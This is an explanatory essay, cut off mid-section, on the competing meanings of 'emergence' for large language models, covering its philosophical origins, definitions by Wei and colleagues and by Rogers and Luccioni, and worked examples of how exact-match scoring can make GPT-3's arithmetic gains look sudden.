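# What "emergence" means in machine learning: sudden appearance, gradual appearance and unexpected ability

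## Where the word comes from and what it is applied to in machine learning

In machine learning, "emergence" usually refers to the appearance of abilities that nobody built into a system piece by piece. Researchers apply the word mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn their abilities from enormous amounts of text. Researchers have never agreed on one meaning for the word, so two people who call an ability emergent may mean different things.

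*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and listed three-digit arithmetic among the tasks it did well. Someone who says that three-digit addition emerged in GPT-3 may mean several things. They may mean that smaller versions of the model got almost every sum wrong, and that scores then rose sharply within a narrow range of sizes. They may mean that OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text and did not set out to teach it to add. They may just be surprised, because nobody forecast that a model of this size would be able to add. A researcher who studies the inside of networks may mean that GPT-3 came to contain something like a procedure for adding, with columns and carries, so that one could predict its answers from the procedure and ignore the billions of numbers that make up the network.

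One of these claims can be true when another is false. The scores could rise suddenly even if the training text contained thousands of worked sums. A gradual improvement could still surprise everyone if nobody had thought to test for it. A model could also answer many sums from memory, without any internal procedure for working them out.

### The word before language models

The British philosopher George Henry Lewes proposed "emergent" as a technical term in 1875, in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage from his *Problems of Life and Mind*. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) misdates this to 1877. Lewes contrasted an emergent with a "resultant", which is the sum or difference of the forces that produce it. For example, a planet's orbit follows from its motion along a tangent and its motion towards the sun, and a student can find the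 result by drawing a diagonal. An emergent comes from unlike things acting together, usually in a way that nobody can trace. Heat added to heat gives a measurable total, but heat added to different substances expands one, melts another and makes a third crystallise. Water was another of his examples, because it resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen.

Lewes thought the label might be temporary. A formula might some day express how the two gases become a liquid, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". His term therefore described the state of human knowledge as much as water. Of the current meanings, his is closest to surprise, and he says nothing there about how quickly an effect appears. John Stuart Mill had drawn a similar distinction in 1843, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties*. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad set a much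 stricter condition, that no one could deduce the properties of the whole even from complete knowledge of the parts, taken separately or in other combinations.

Machine-learning researchers more often cite the physicist Anderson. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denied that anyone could therefore work out the rest of science from them. Large collections of particles are "different" in that they have properties that scientists can describe only with new concepts and new laws, and he considered the search for them as fundamental as particle physics. His warning example was superconductivity, which physicists explained only about thirty years after they had all the laws they needed. The article does not use the word "emergence". *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, dates Anderson's first printed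 use of the word to 1981.

His first example shows that the argument depends little on abruptness. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid, with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen can pass through the base by quantum tunnelling, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid twice as heavy, turns over at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it turning over at a measurable rate, although in theory it would do so in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about forty atoms, never turns over. The two orientations are equivalent under the laws of physics for every molecule in the series, but the need for a new description grows gradually, until a chemist has to treat the sugar molecule's handedness as a fixed fact about it.

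Anderson also wrote about sharp phase transitions, and about crystals that "suddenly and unpredictably" show a new symmetry. But transitions are perfectly sharp only in an idealised system of infinitely many particles, and he pointed out that a real atomic nucleus only approaches such behaviour. McKenzie uses other cases from physics to show that novelty and abruptness can occur separately. Glasses acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool. Density jumps when a liquid boils, but he considers the difference between liquid and gas one of degree, because a liquid can become a gas without any jump if temperature and pressure change along a suitable path. A steep curve for a language model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense, and Berti and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

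Ten years after Anderson's article, the word reached neural networks. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large number of very simple units could together act as a memory. Each unit in his network is either on (1) or off (0). From time to time it adds up the signals from the other units, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield fixed the connection between units *i* and *j* as

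T_ij = Σ_s (2V_i^s − 1)(2V_j^s − 1),

where V_i^s is the state of unit *i* in pattern *s*. Every pattern in which the two units agree adds 1 to the connection, and every pattern in which they differ subtracts 1. Because the connections are symmetrical, the network behaves like a ball rolling downhill: each change of state lowers a quantity that corresponds to energy, until the network comes to rest. Provided there are not too many stored patterns, they form hollows in this landscape. Start the network from an incomplete or damaged version of a pattern, and it usually settles into the whole of it. Hopfield's illustration was a journal reference that one could recover from a co-author's name and the year.

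In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, the network reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time if no more than five units started in the wrong state. With more wrong units, the success rate fell smoothly. Recall worsened only gradually as more connections were broken.

The memory is emergent in the sense that no single unit holds it. Hopfield deliberately chose a storage rule that would produce it. It did not require a critical network size, since capacity grew in proportion to the number of units, at about 0.15 patterns per unit. He did describe one collapse caused by overloading, in which patterns added beyond the capacity made all the stored ones irretrievable.

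By this standard, everything a modern neural network can do is emergent, including spelling and addition. As CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, says in an explainer on the subject, engineers design the network's structure and training procedure, and the abilities come out of training. Anyone who singles out one ability as emergent must therefore mean something narrower, and the tests for the narrower meanings rely on a few technical terms.

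### How researchers train and test a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start out random. A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. A common word such as "cat" may be one token, while a rare word may take four.

In *next-token training*, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is about 1.6 for a probability of 0.2, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for 1. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

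A model trained this way can do other tasks if someone phrases them as text to continue. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of an unfinished sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of". A sum with nothing after the equals sign works the same way.

*Scale* is the size of the training effort. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A *scaling curve* plots performance against scale for a series of models. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3 itself. The second-largest had 13 billion,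 so they had no measurements in the more than thirteenfold gap between it and GPT-3. If a score is low on one side of that gap and high on the other, the plot cannot show whether the rise between them was steep or steady.

This performance is often a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. *Chance level* is the score expected from guessing. It is 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, but close to zero for three-digit addition, which has about 1,800 possible answers. Training text comes largely from the web, so it may include the test questions, a problem researchers call *contamination*. Brown and colleagues looked for contamination and found little effect on most of their datasets. They withheld or flagged scores they suspected were inflated.

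The wording of the prompt affects the score too. In *few-shot prompting* the tester puts some solved examples, such as "412 + 305 = 717", before the question. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted within GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. They called the test one-shot if the prompt included one example and zero-shot if it contained only an instruction. GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent zero-shot and 71.2 per cent few-shot on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

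*In-context learning* means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. "Learning" may be too strong a word, because Brown and colleagues left open whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. That difference is crucial to any claim that a model has an ability nobody trained it for.

*Instruction tuning*, by contrast, changes the parameters. It is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Summarise this letter in one sentence" paired with a good summary. The version of GPT-3 tested in 2020 had not been trained this way, but a model that has may have been trained on the ability in question.

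Training also involves chance. The parameters begin at random values, and the training text is usually shuffled. A *random seed* is the number that determines both. Two runs with the same design, data and compute but different seeds produce different networks, and one may be better at addition than the other.

### Why loss falls smoothly when single scores do not

Loss falls smoothly as scale increases, and Brown and colleagues noted that it correlates well with performance on many tasks. Their eight models also improved fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. Other scores may stay near chance through several increases in scale and then climb quickly, as in CSET's example of three-digit addition.

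Part of the explanation is that the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and that a model of one size guesses these digits at random while the next larger model predicts them perfectly. The loss on each digit falls from about 2.3 to zero, but this lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002, too little to see on a plot. Many such changes at different scales can add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth loss curve is compatible with sudden changes in particular abilities.

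The scoring method can also create a jump when the underlying ability improves steadily. *Exact match* counts an answer only if every token is right. Suppose the answer to a sum has three digits, each a separate token, and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of a correct answer is then *p*³. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the score from 0.1 per cent to 12.5 per cent, and the same increase again, to 0.9, lifts it to 73 per cent. With ten-digit answers the jump is sharper, from 0.1 per cent when *p* is 0.5 to 35 per cent when *p* is 0.9. A *continuous metric*, which gives partial credit, would show steady progress.

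A steep curve for addition may come from a real change in the network or from the scoring method, and the curve alone does not show which.

### Questions to put to a claim of emergence

The first question below comes first because its answer decides which of the others matter.

1. What does the speaker mean: a steep rise in scores, an ability that nobody trained for, a surprise, or a change inside the network?
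2. Does a steep rise remain under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, and did the test have enough questions to detect low levels of success?
3. What does the horizontal axis measure, and does the rise come back when someone repeats the training with a different random seed?
4. Who made a forecast before the result was known, and from what information?
5. Did anyone aim training at the ability, and did the training data contain anything that could teach it?
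6. Has anyone looked inside the network and found a simpler description that predicts what it does?
7. What result would lead the speaker to give up the claim?

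## Working out which meaning a claim uses

Most machine-learning papers that define emergence take their definition from a few texts published in 2021 and 2022. Later authors often cite these texts together, although the definitions differ.

### Definitions from 2021 and 2022

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) called GPT-3's few-shot performance "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, later took this phrase as the standard example of one usage of "emergence". The phrase contains one claim about what OpenAI did in training and another about what people expected, so each needs its own evidence.

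According to the essay *Let's Talk About Emergence*, Bommasani and colleagues relied on comparing GPT-3, which is capable of in-context learning, with its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor GPT-2, which is not. That comparison supports yet another claim, that the ability is present only at scale. It doesn't show how steeply the ability rises, because it includes no measurements between the two sizes.

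In early 2022 Jacob Steinhardt proposed a broader idea of emergence in a blog post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted it in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defining emergence as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". This covers any sudden jump, but also Anderson's series of molecules, in which the need for a new description grows gradually. The definition includes no test for whether a change is qualitative. If scores on an arithmetic test rise from 10 to 60 per cent, one observer may see a new ability and another may see an improvement in an existing one.

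Two other early texts emphasised prediction. *Let's Talk About Emergence* notes that Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) argued for more work on the safety of advanced systems because emergence is unpredictable. Wei and colleagues cite Ganguli and colleagues (2022) for the point that performance on some tasks does not improve continuously with scale, and that nobody can tell in advance which tasks these will be.

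### Three meanings in one paper

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people use the word "emergence" informally and in many ways, and they narrowly define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". This definition applies whether the ability appears suddenly or gradually as models get larger.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above random, which it compares to a phase transition. It also says that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend from smaller models. The paper presents this unpredictability as a consequence of the definition, but it does not follow. Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, score 0, 10,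 20, 30 and 40 per cent on a test where guessing scores zero. The ability is emergent by the definition, because the smallest model lacks it and the larger ones have it. Yet anyone who had seen the first three scores would have predicted the other two. The inference holds only if the forecaster has seen no scores above zero.

The closing discussion of "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses "unpredictable" in another sense, describing few-shot tasks as unpredictable because they are "not explicitly included in pre-training", the initial training on next tokens. This is a claim about the training data. Someone might correctly forecast that a model will manage a task its training text never contained, while a task the text did contain might surprise everyone because nobody knew it was there.

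Absence from training cannot be part of their general definition, as their own list of examples makes clear. The list includes techniques as well as tasks. A technique counts as emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Two entries involve training aimed directly at the ability in question:

- Researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. This helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more.
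- Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and improved a model with 68 billion.

The remark about pre-training covers only few-shot tasks, so there is no contradiction. But a reader who applies it to the whole list will wrongly conclude that researchers didn't train models for any of the listed abilities.

Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears can change. Better training data, for example, might produce the ability in smaller models. Shortly after the instruction-tuning result, Sanh and colleagues (2022) obtained the same behaviour by fine-tuning smaller models of a different design. The claim that an ability is "not present in smaller models" therefore applies to a particular series of models trained in a particular way.

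Later papers differ in which of these meanings they keep. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, describe emergent abilities as those that models acquire without specific training, and their definition does not mention suddenness. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, summarise the usual claim as one about abilities that arise "suddenly and unexpectedly", but would themselves require a simpler internal description that predicts the network's behaviour. Berti and colleagues also record a looser usage, which they attribute to the media, where "emergent" covers every ability that develops implicitly during next-token training and that a tester can bring out with a prompt.

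### What Rogers and Luccioni separate

Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, and Sasha Luccioni, of the AI company Hugging Face, examined five common claims about language models. One was that the models have emergent properties. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of that phrase in current research:

- a property that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it to, as in Bommasani and colleagues' remark on GPT-3;
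- a property that a model learned from its training data, as when Deshpande and colleagues (2023) treat emergence as evidence for the advantages of pre-training;
- a property that smaller models lack and larger ones have, as in the formal definition of Wei and colleagues;
- a property that goes from absent to present sharply and at an unforeseeable scale, which is what Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) said made emergence intriguing.

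Berti and colleagues conclude that the definitions they collected differ less over what emergence is than over where to look for it. That fairly describes the dispute between people who study benchmark curves and people who study the inside of networks, but it does not fit the list above. If a model learned to translate from translated passages in its training text, Deshpande and colleagues would call the ability emergent because it was learned from those passages, and others would deny that it was emergent for the same reason. The two sides could look at the same passages and still disagree about what emergence is.

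Rogers and Luccioni argue that some of these usages mean only "learned". Researchers who call whatever a model picked up from its data "emergent" are describing the expected outcome of successful training, and could say "learned property" instead. In slides for a September lecture, Rogers (2025) asks whether people could just say "machine learning". She suggests "training dynamics" for abilities that "emerge" during a training run.

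They extend the argument to presence at scale. If two models both train on text that resembles the test, the larger has more capacity to learn from it and should do better. Learning is then enough to explain why an ability is present only in larger models. This is a good reason not to find such cases mysterious, but "learned" still doesn't mean "present only at scale", since models of every size learn to spell common words. A claim that an ability needs a certain scale can still be true, and useful to someone deciding how large a model to train, even when the training data fully explain where the ability came from.

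Rogers and Luccioni also question whether smaller models lack the abilities, since other researchers had obtained similar few-shot behaviour from much smaller models. One could object that those researchers gave the models a great deal of help, for example by reformatting the questions. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the few-shot scores of large models often depend on help too, because testers choose the prompts carefully. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore has to specify how much help the tester gave.

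They accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a steep rise may come from the scoring method. They add that developers commonly release models at about 13 billion, 70 billion and more than 150 billion parameters, which is too few sizes to show that a rise is steep.

Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two readings of "emergent" when it describes a property that nobody trained for. On the first, nothing in the training data could have taught the model the property. On the second, the data may have taught it explicitly, as long as the developers were unaware of this. They remark that if developers' ignorance is enough for emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web. Their example is ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, which is to be expected because the web is full of chess transcripts.

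If "emergent" means that the training data taught the model nothing relevant to the ability, the claim is much more interesting and much harder to support. People outside a company can't check training data it hasn't disclosed. Even with open data, researchers had no method for tracing an output back to all the text that might have made it possible. Rogers and Luccioni therefore knew of no evidence for any emergent property of this kind, and called the idea a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking". Their argument puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but it does not show that such properties cannot exist.

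Their two readings do not cover a common case. OpenAI's researchers presumably knew that web text contains sums, but they did not collect it to teach GPT-3 to add. Addition is emergent on neither reading, because the data could have taught it and the developers presumably knew what the data contained. Yet it is natural to say that nobody trained GPT-3 to add. This is the weak form of "not trained for", in which no training was aimed at the ability. In the strong form, the training data contained nothing that could teach it. Claims that developers did not know what was in their data belong with claims about what people anticipated.

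### How researchers use the word

Rogers also surveyed 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies language with computers. She reports in the 2025 slides that most of them took "emergence" to mean roughly "generalization", and that most did not believe in it. In July 2024 she had written on the social network Bluesky that the most common of the four senses in her polls was "properties not backed by training data". She said this sense gets the most headlines and has the least evidence.

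The two reports are consistent if generalisation means going beyond anything the training data could teach. The word usually has a weaker meaning, under which a model that trained on some sums and gets different sums right has generalised, even though its data taught it to add. Hardly anyone doubts that models do this, so respondents who disbelieved in emergence probably had something stronger in mind. The answer "generalisation" also does little to show what is special about emergence, because researchers give it to other questions too. When Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers about intelligence in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, generalisation was among the criteria on which they most agreed, along with adaptability and reasoning.

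Polls about whether people believe in emergence are hard to interpret when respondents disagree about what the word means. One respondent may reject emergence because she thinks the jumps come from the scoring method, and another because he thinks the training data explain everything. Their answers would look the same in a poll. The order of questions may matter as well. Rogers polled the audience at a Copenhagen conference in November 2023 before going through any definitions, which is a way to learn how people react to the word unprompted (*A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties*, 2023). No poll can settle whether a model has an ability that it did not learn from its training data.

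Counting papers avoids asking people what they believe, but someone still has to decide what to count. In *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, de Wynter (2025) examined more than 2,000 works released between 2020 and 2024 that cite the GPT-3 or GPT-4 papers. A GPT-4 model labelled each paper from its text, using a list of things to look for, and had to quote the first line that matched. One item on the list was "Claims of emergence", with no definition, so the count could include both a paper about steep scaling curves and a paper about chatbots that invent their own customs.

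The abstract of a 2024 draft listed a decline in claims of emergent behaviour among the main trends. The published abstract leaves this out, though the final text still describes such claims as common but declining. Almost half of the papers date from 2024, so the share claiming emergence could have fallen while the number grew. De Wynter also found that authors who claimed emergence rarely supported it with statistical tests or a breakdown of errors.

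De Wynter checked the model's labels against his own reading of 100 papers. The model was right about emergence in 83 of them, one of its lower scores. Errors at that rate can badly distort a count. If one paper in ten claimed emergence, and the model mislabelled 17 per cent of both kinds of paper, it would flag about 24 per cent of all papers, and nearly two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. However, de Wynter noticed that the model tended to miss matching passages, which would lower the count. The trend is more reliable than the count itself, because constant error rates would make a real decline look smaller but would not create a false one. But if researchers changed their vocabulary over the period, the model's error rate may have changed too. They may also have used the word less while making the same claims under another name.

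Berti and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers and judged the definition of Wei and colleagues to be the most used in academic work. Their method favours that result because they searched for the phrase "emergent abilities", which is in the title of Wei and colleagues' paper, and then followed citations outwards from the founding works. Two of the three papers they cite for the judgement also support it weakly. One is by Ganguli and colleagues, whom Wei and colleagues cite as earlier work. The other is by Lu and colleagues, whose abstract defines emergent abilities by the absence of specific training. A paper may cite one definition and use another, so counting citations cannot establish what authors mean. Rogers's polls suggest that researchers prefer a different definition, though each finding could be right for the papers or people it covers.

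### Sorting a particular claim

Even a perfect count of usage would give only the odds that a given author means one thing or another. To find out, a reader can ask which words state the claim, what the author compares the ability with, and what result would refute the claim. The wording allows a quick first guess, but it misleads when an author uses "unpredictable" for something absent from the training data, as Wei and colleagues do. The comparison is a better guide, and the refuting result is the best because it distinguishes meanings that sound alike.

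| Meaning | Typical words | The ability is compared with | A refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present only at scale | "only in large models", "unlocks" | smaller models in the same series | a smaller model in the series that does the task |
| Sudden appearance | "suddenly", "threshold", "jump" | a steady rise across the series | comparable gains at every step in scale |
| Unanticipated | "surprising", "unexpected" | forecasts from before the result | a correct forecast by the people in question |
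| Not trained for, weak form | "nobody taught it to" | the aims of the developers | training material chosen to teach the ability |
| Not trained for, strong form | "spontaneously", "from nothing" | the contents of the training data | text from which the model could have learned it |
| Internal reorganisation | "mechanism", "circuit" | a description parameter by parameter | behaviour that the simpler description fails to predict |
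| Learned | "acquires", "picks up" | the network before training | an untrained network that does equally well |

A sentence may use more than one meaning and so need more than one row of the table. If the author would keep the claim even if every result in the last column were found, the word "emergent" adds nothing to the sentence.

In *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a 2025 post on John D. Cook's blog, Wayne Joubert makes a typical claim about scale. Joubert writes that at a certain number of parameters, "suddenly the LLM is capable of performing a new task" that was "not possible at a smaller size". This implies both that larger models have an ability smaller ones lack and that the ability appears suddenly. Steady progress at intermediate sizes would refute only the suddenness. "Not possible" is a stronger claim than either, because it means that no smaller model could do the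 task. Testing a series of models can show that no smaller model in the series did it, but one smaller model that succeeded after better training would refute the claim that none could. Finding the task in the training data would not refute any of these claims, because Joubert makes no claim about what the models trained on.

The word "spontaneously" adds a different sort of claim, that nobody supplied the behavior. Ashery and colleagues had language models play a naming game in which paired players try to coordinate on a name. *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (Barrie and Tornberg, 2025) describes the result by saying that the models "spontaneously develop linguistic conventions" like those of human societies. If "spontaneously" means that the experimenters did not dictate the conventions, only an instruction in the experiment would refute the claim.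 If it means that the models created conventions they had not already met, evidence that their training text contained those conventions counts against it.

Barrie and Tornberg dispute the stronger claim, arguing that the models recognised the structure of the game and reproduced conventions from their training. Their title describes the two explanations as "observationally equivalent", which would mean that the experiment cannot distinguish between them and the claim is merely unsupported. Their abstract goes further and calls data leakage the better explanation. Neither objection applies to the weaker claim that nobody told the models which convention to adopt.

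*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a graduate textbook, makes its claim in a heading, so the reader has to infer more of the meaning. Its section on systems of several models is entitled "Role-Based versus Emergent Interaction". Since the heading contrasts "emergent" with "role-based", "emergent" is most naturally read as describing behaviour that no designer assigned. A division of labour can be emergent in this sense regardless of how large the models are or how quickly the pattern appears. Evidence against such a claim would be found in the *harness*, the textbook's name for the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and controls how it is called. A line in the harness that made one model the manager and the others its staff would refute the claim. Stories about managers in the training text would not, since a model can know about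 managers and still take up the role without being told to.

### Suddenness and training are independent

People most easily confuse the claim that an ability appeared suddenly with the claim that nobody trained for it. The table below shows the combinations of the two, with separate rows for the weak and strong forms of "not trained for".

| | Sudden appearance | Gradual appearance |
|---|---|---|
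| Training aimed at the ability | Eight-digit addition with written-out steps, where the training helped only models above a threshold size | Predicting the next token, where loss falls smoothly with scale |
| No training aimed at the ability (weak form) | Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3, with scores close to zero below 13 billion parameters | Most of the few-shot tasks on which Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its smaller versions |
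| Nothing in the data could teach it (strong form) | No established example | No established example |

The four filled cells show that neither property implies the other, so a smooth curve is no evidence about what the model trained on. One row is empty because, as Rogers and Luccioni point out, there is no method for ruling out every relevant piece of training text. A good method might fill the row or show that it should stay empty.

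Eight-digit addition is the least secure of the four examples, because Wei and colleagues report the size at which a training method begins to help, which does not show how steeply performance rises beyond that size.

Changing the scoring rule can also move an ability to another column, turning a sudden appearance into a gradual one. Wei and colleagues took six tasks where improvement looks sudden under ordinary scoring and measured the loss on the correct answers instead. The loss was already improving in models too small to score above chance. Changing the scoring rule cannot move an ability to another row, because the rows depend on what went into training.

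## Checking whether the jump comes from the scoring rule or the size of the test

Most of the evidence that abilities appear suddenly comes from language models of 2020 to 2022. Wei and colleagues collected it in a table that lists the smallest model to clearly beat chance on each task. The table below takes six of their entries and adds the next smaller model they list from the same series.

| Task | Series | Smallest model above chance (parameters) | Next smaller model | Gap in size |
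|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 2 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 13 billion | 13 times |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 13 billion | 13 times |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7.1 billion | 1.4 billion | 5 times |
| TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 39 times |
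| Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 62 billion | 9 times |

These thresholds are approximate and don't carry over to other model series. On TruthfulQA, Gopher failed with 7.1 billion parameters and succeeded with 280 billion, so the threshold could lie anywhere between those sizes. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and Google LaMDA models, with 175 and 137 billion parameters, scored near chance, while PaLM beat chance with 62 billion. The tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers.

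Three-digit addition is the best-documented case. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives it as the first example of an ability that appears abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. There was no model between those two sizes, which differ thirteenfold.

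### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a researcher's choice of scoring rule can produce curves like these from steady progress, and that small tests make the effect worse. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their argument starts from the loss. If the loss on each token is *l*, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−*l*). For an answer of *L* tokens, each right or wrong independently of the others, this gives

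exact match ≈ (e^(−*l*))^*L* = e^(−*L·l*).

The table below works this out for ten-token answers and a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in scale.

| Relative scale | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 36.8% |
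| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The loss halves at every step, but the values in the last column barely change at first and then climb steeply. The apparent threshold also depends on the length of the answer. If the answers had twenty tokens instead of ten, every exact-match score would move down one row, because doubling the length cancels out one halving of the loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues used a steadily falling loss of this kind as an illustration, and said that their argument did not require that formula. Later summaries can make the steady fall sound like a finding. For example, van Duijn and colleagues write in their 2026 textbook that the underlying metrics "follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales". That may be true of a given task, but researchers would have to measure the task to know.

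### When the formula fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. Errors tend to occur together. A model that cannot carry will often get several digits of a sum wrong at once, while one that has mastered carrying will get them all right. In the extreme case, every answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Exact match then equals the accuracy on a single digit, however long the answer, so the scoring rule adds no steepness and any steep curve must have another cause.

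The formula also fails when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose every answer is ten tokens long, and a model has a loss of zero on half the questions and 0.8 per token on the other half. It gets about 50 per cent of the questions right, but the formula predicts 1.8 per cent from the average loss of 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking at easy and hard questions separately, because a mixture of the two can create an apparent threshold.

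The formula also assumes that a program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Testers often have the program take the most probable token instead. If the correct token has a probability of 45 per cent and no other token has a higher one, the program then picks it every time.

Varying the length of the answers is one way to check the independence assumption. If the assumption holds, accuracy should fall by roughly the same factor with each added token.

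### What a small test can miss

Suppose each model in the ten-token example takes a test of 100 questions. The smallest model has a true accuracy of 0.03 per cent, so it will score zero about 97 per cent of the time. The second model has a true accuracy of 1.8 per cent and will score zero on about one test in six. A plot of the scores may therefore make it look as if both models lack the ability, when they have it weakly.

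A score of zero should therefore be reported with the number of questions. As a rule of thumb, if a model gets none of *n* questions right, its true accuracy could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 100 questions, that is 3 per cent. A tester would need about 9,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one correct answer from the smallest model in the example.

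Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. Guessing already earns a fair score, and on a small test, chance variation in scores can look like a jump. Wei and colleagues caution that one of their BIG-bench tasks had only 32 questions. Small tests are still in use. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), which compares two ways of running AI agents, used 50 questions for each comparison and warns that differences below about 10 percentage points may not be significant. Larger differences may also be due to chance. If two systems each have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and take separate 50-question tests, their scores will differ by at least 10 points more than a third of the time.

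The size of the test does not explain GPT-3's jump in accuracy on addition problems, because Brown and colleagues gave every model 2,000 problems of each type. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.90 per cent, or 18 correct answers, while guessing would produce about one.

The scoring rule explains more of the jump than the size of the test does. The table below shows the few-shot scores of all eight models, with a rough estimate of their accuracy on each digit. The estimate is the cube root of the score, which assumes that every answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right or wrong independently. Some of the sums have four digits, and GPT-3's tokens could hold several digits, so only the general shape of the trend in these estimates is meaningful.

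| Parameters | Three-digit addition, exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 17% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 18% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

The implied accuracy rises much less abruptly than the exact-match score, and it shows some early progress that is barely visible in the score. But it still gains only about 10 points while the models grow fiftyfold, then more than doubles when model size doubles. On this estimate, exact-match scoring accounts for only part of the jump.

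### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

They first scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they instead used *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. Since the answers were the same, the difference came entirely from the scoring.

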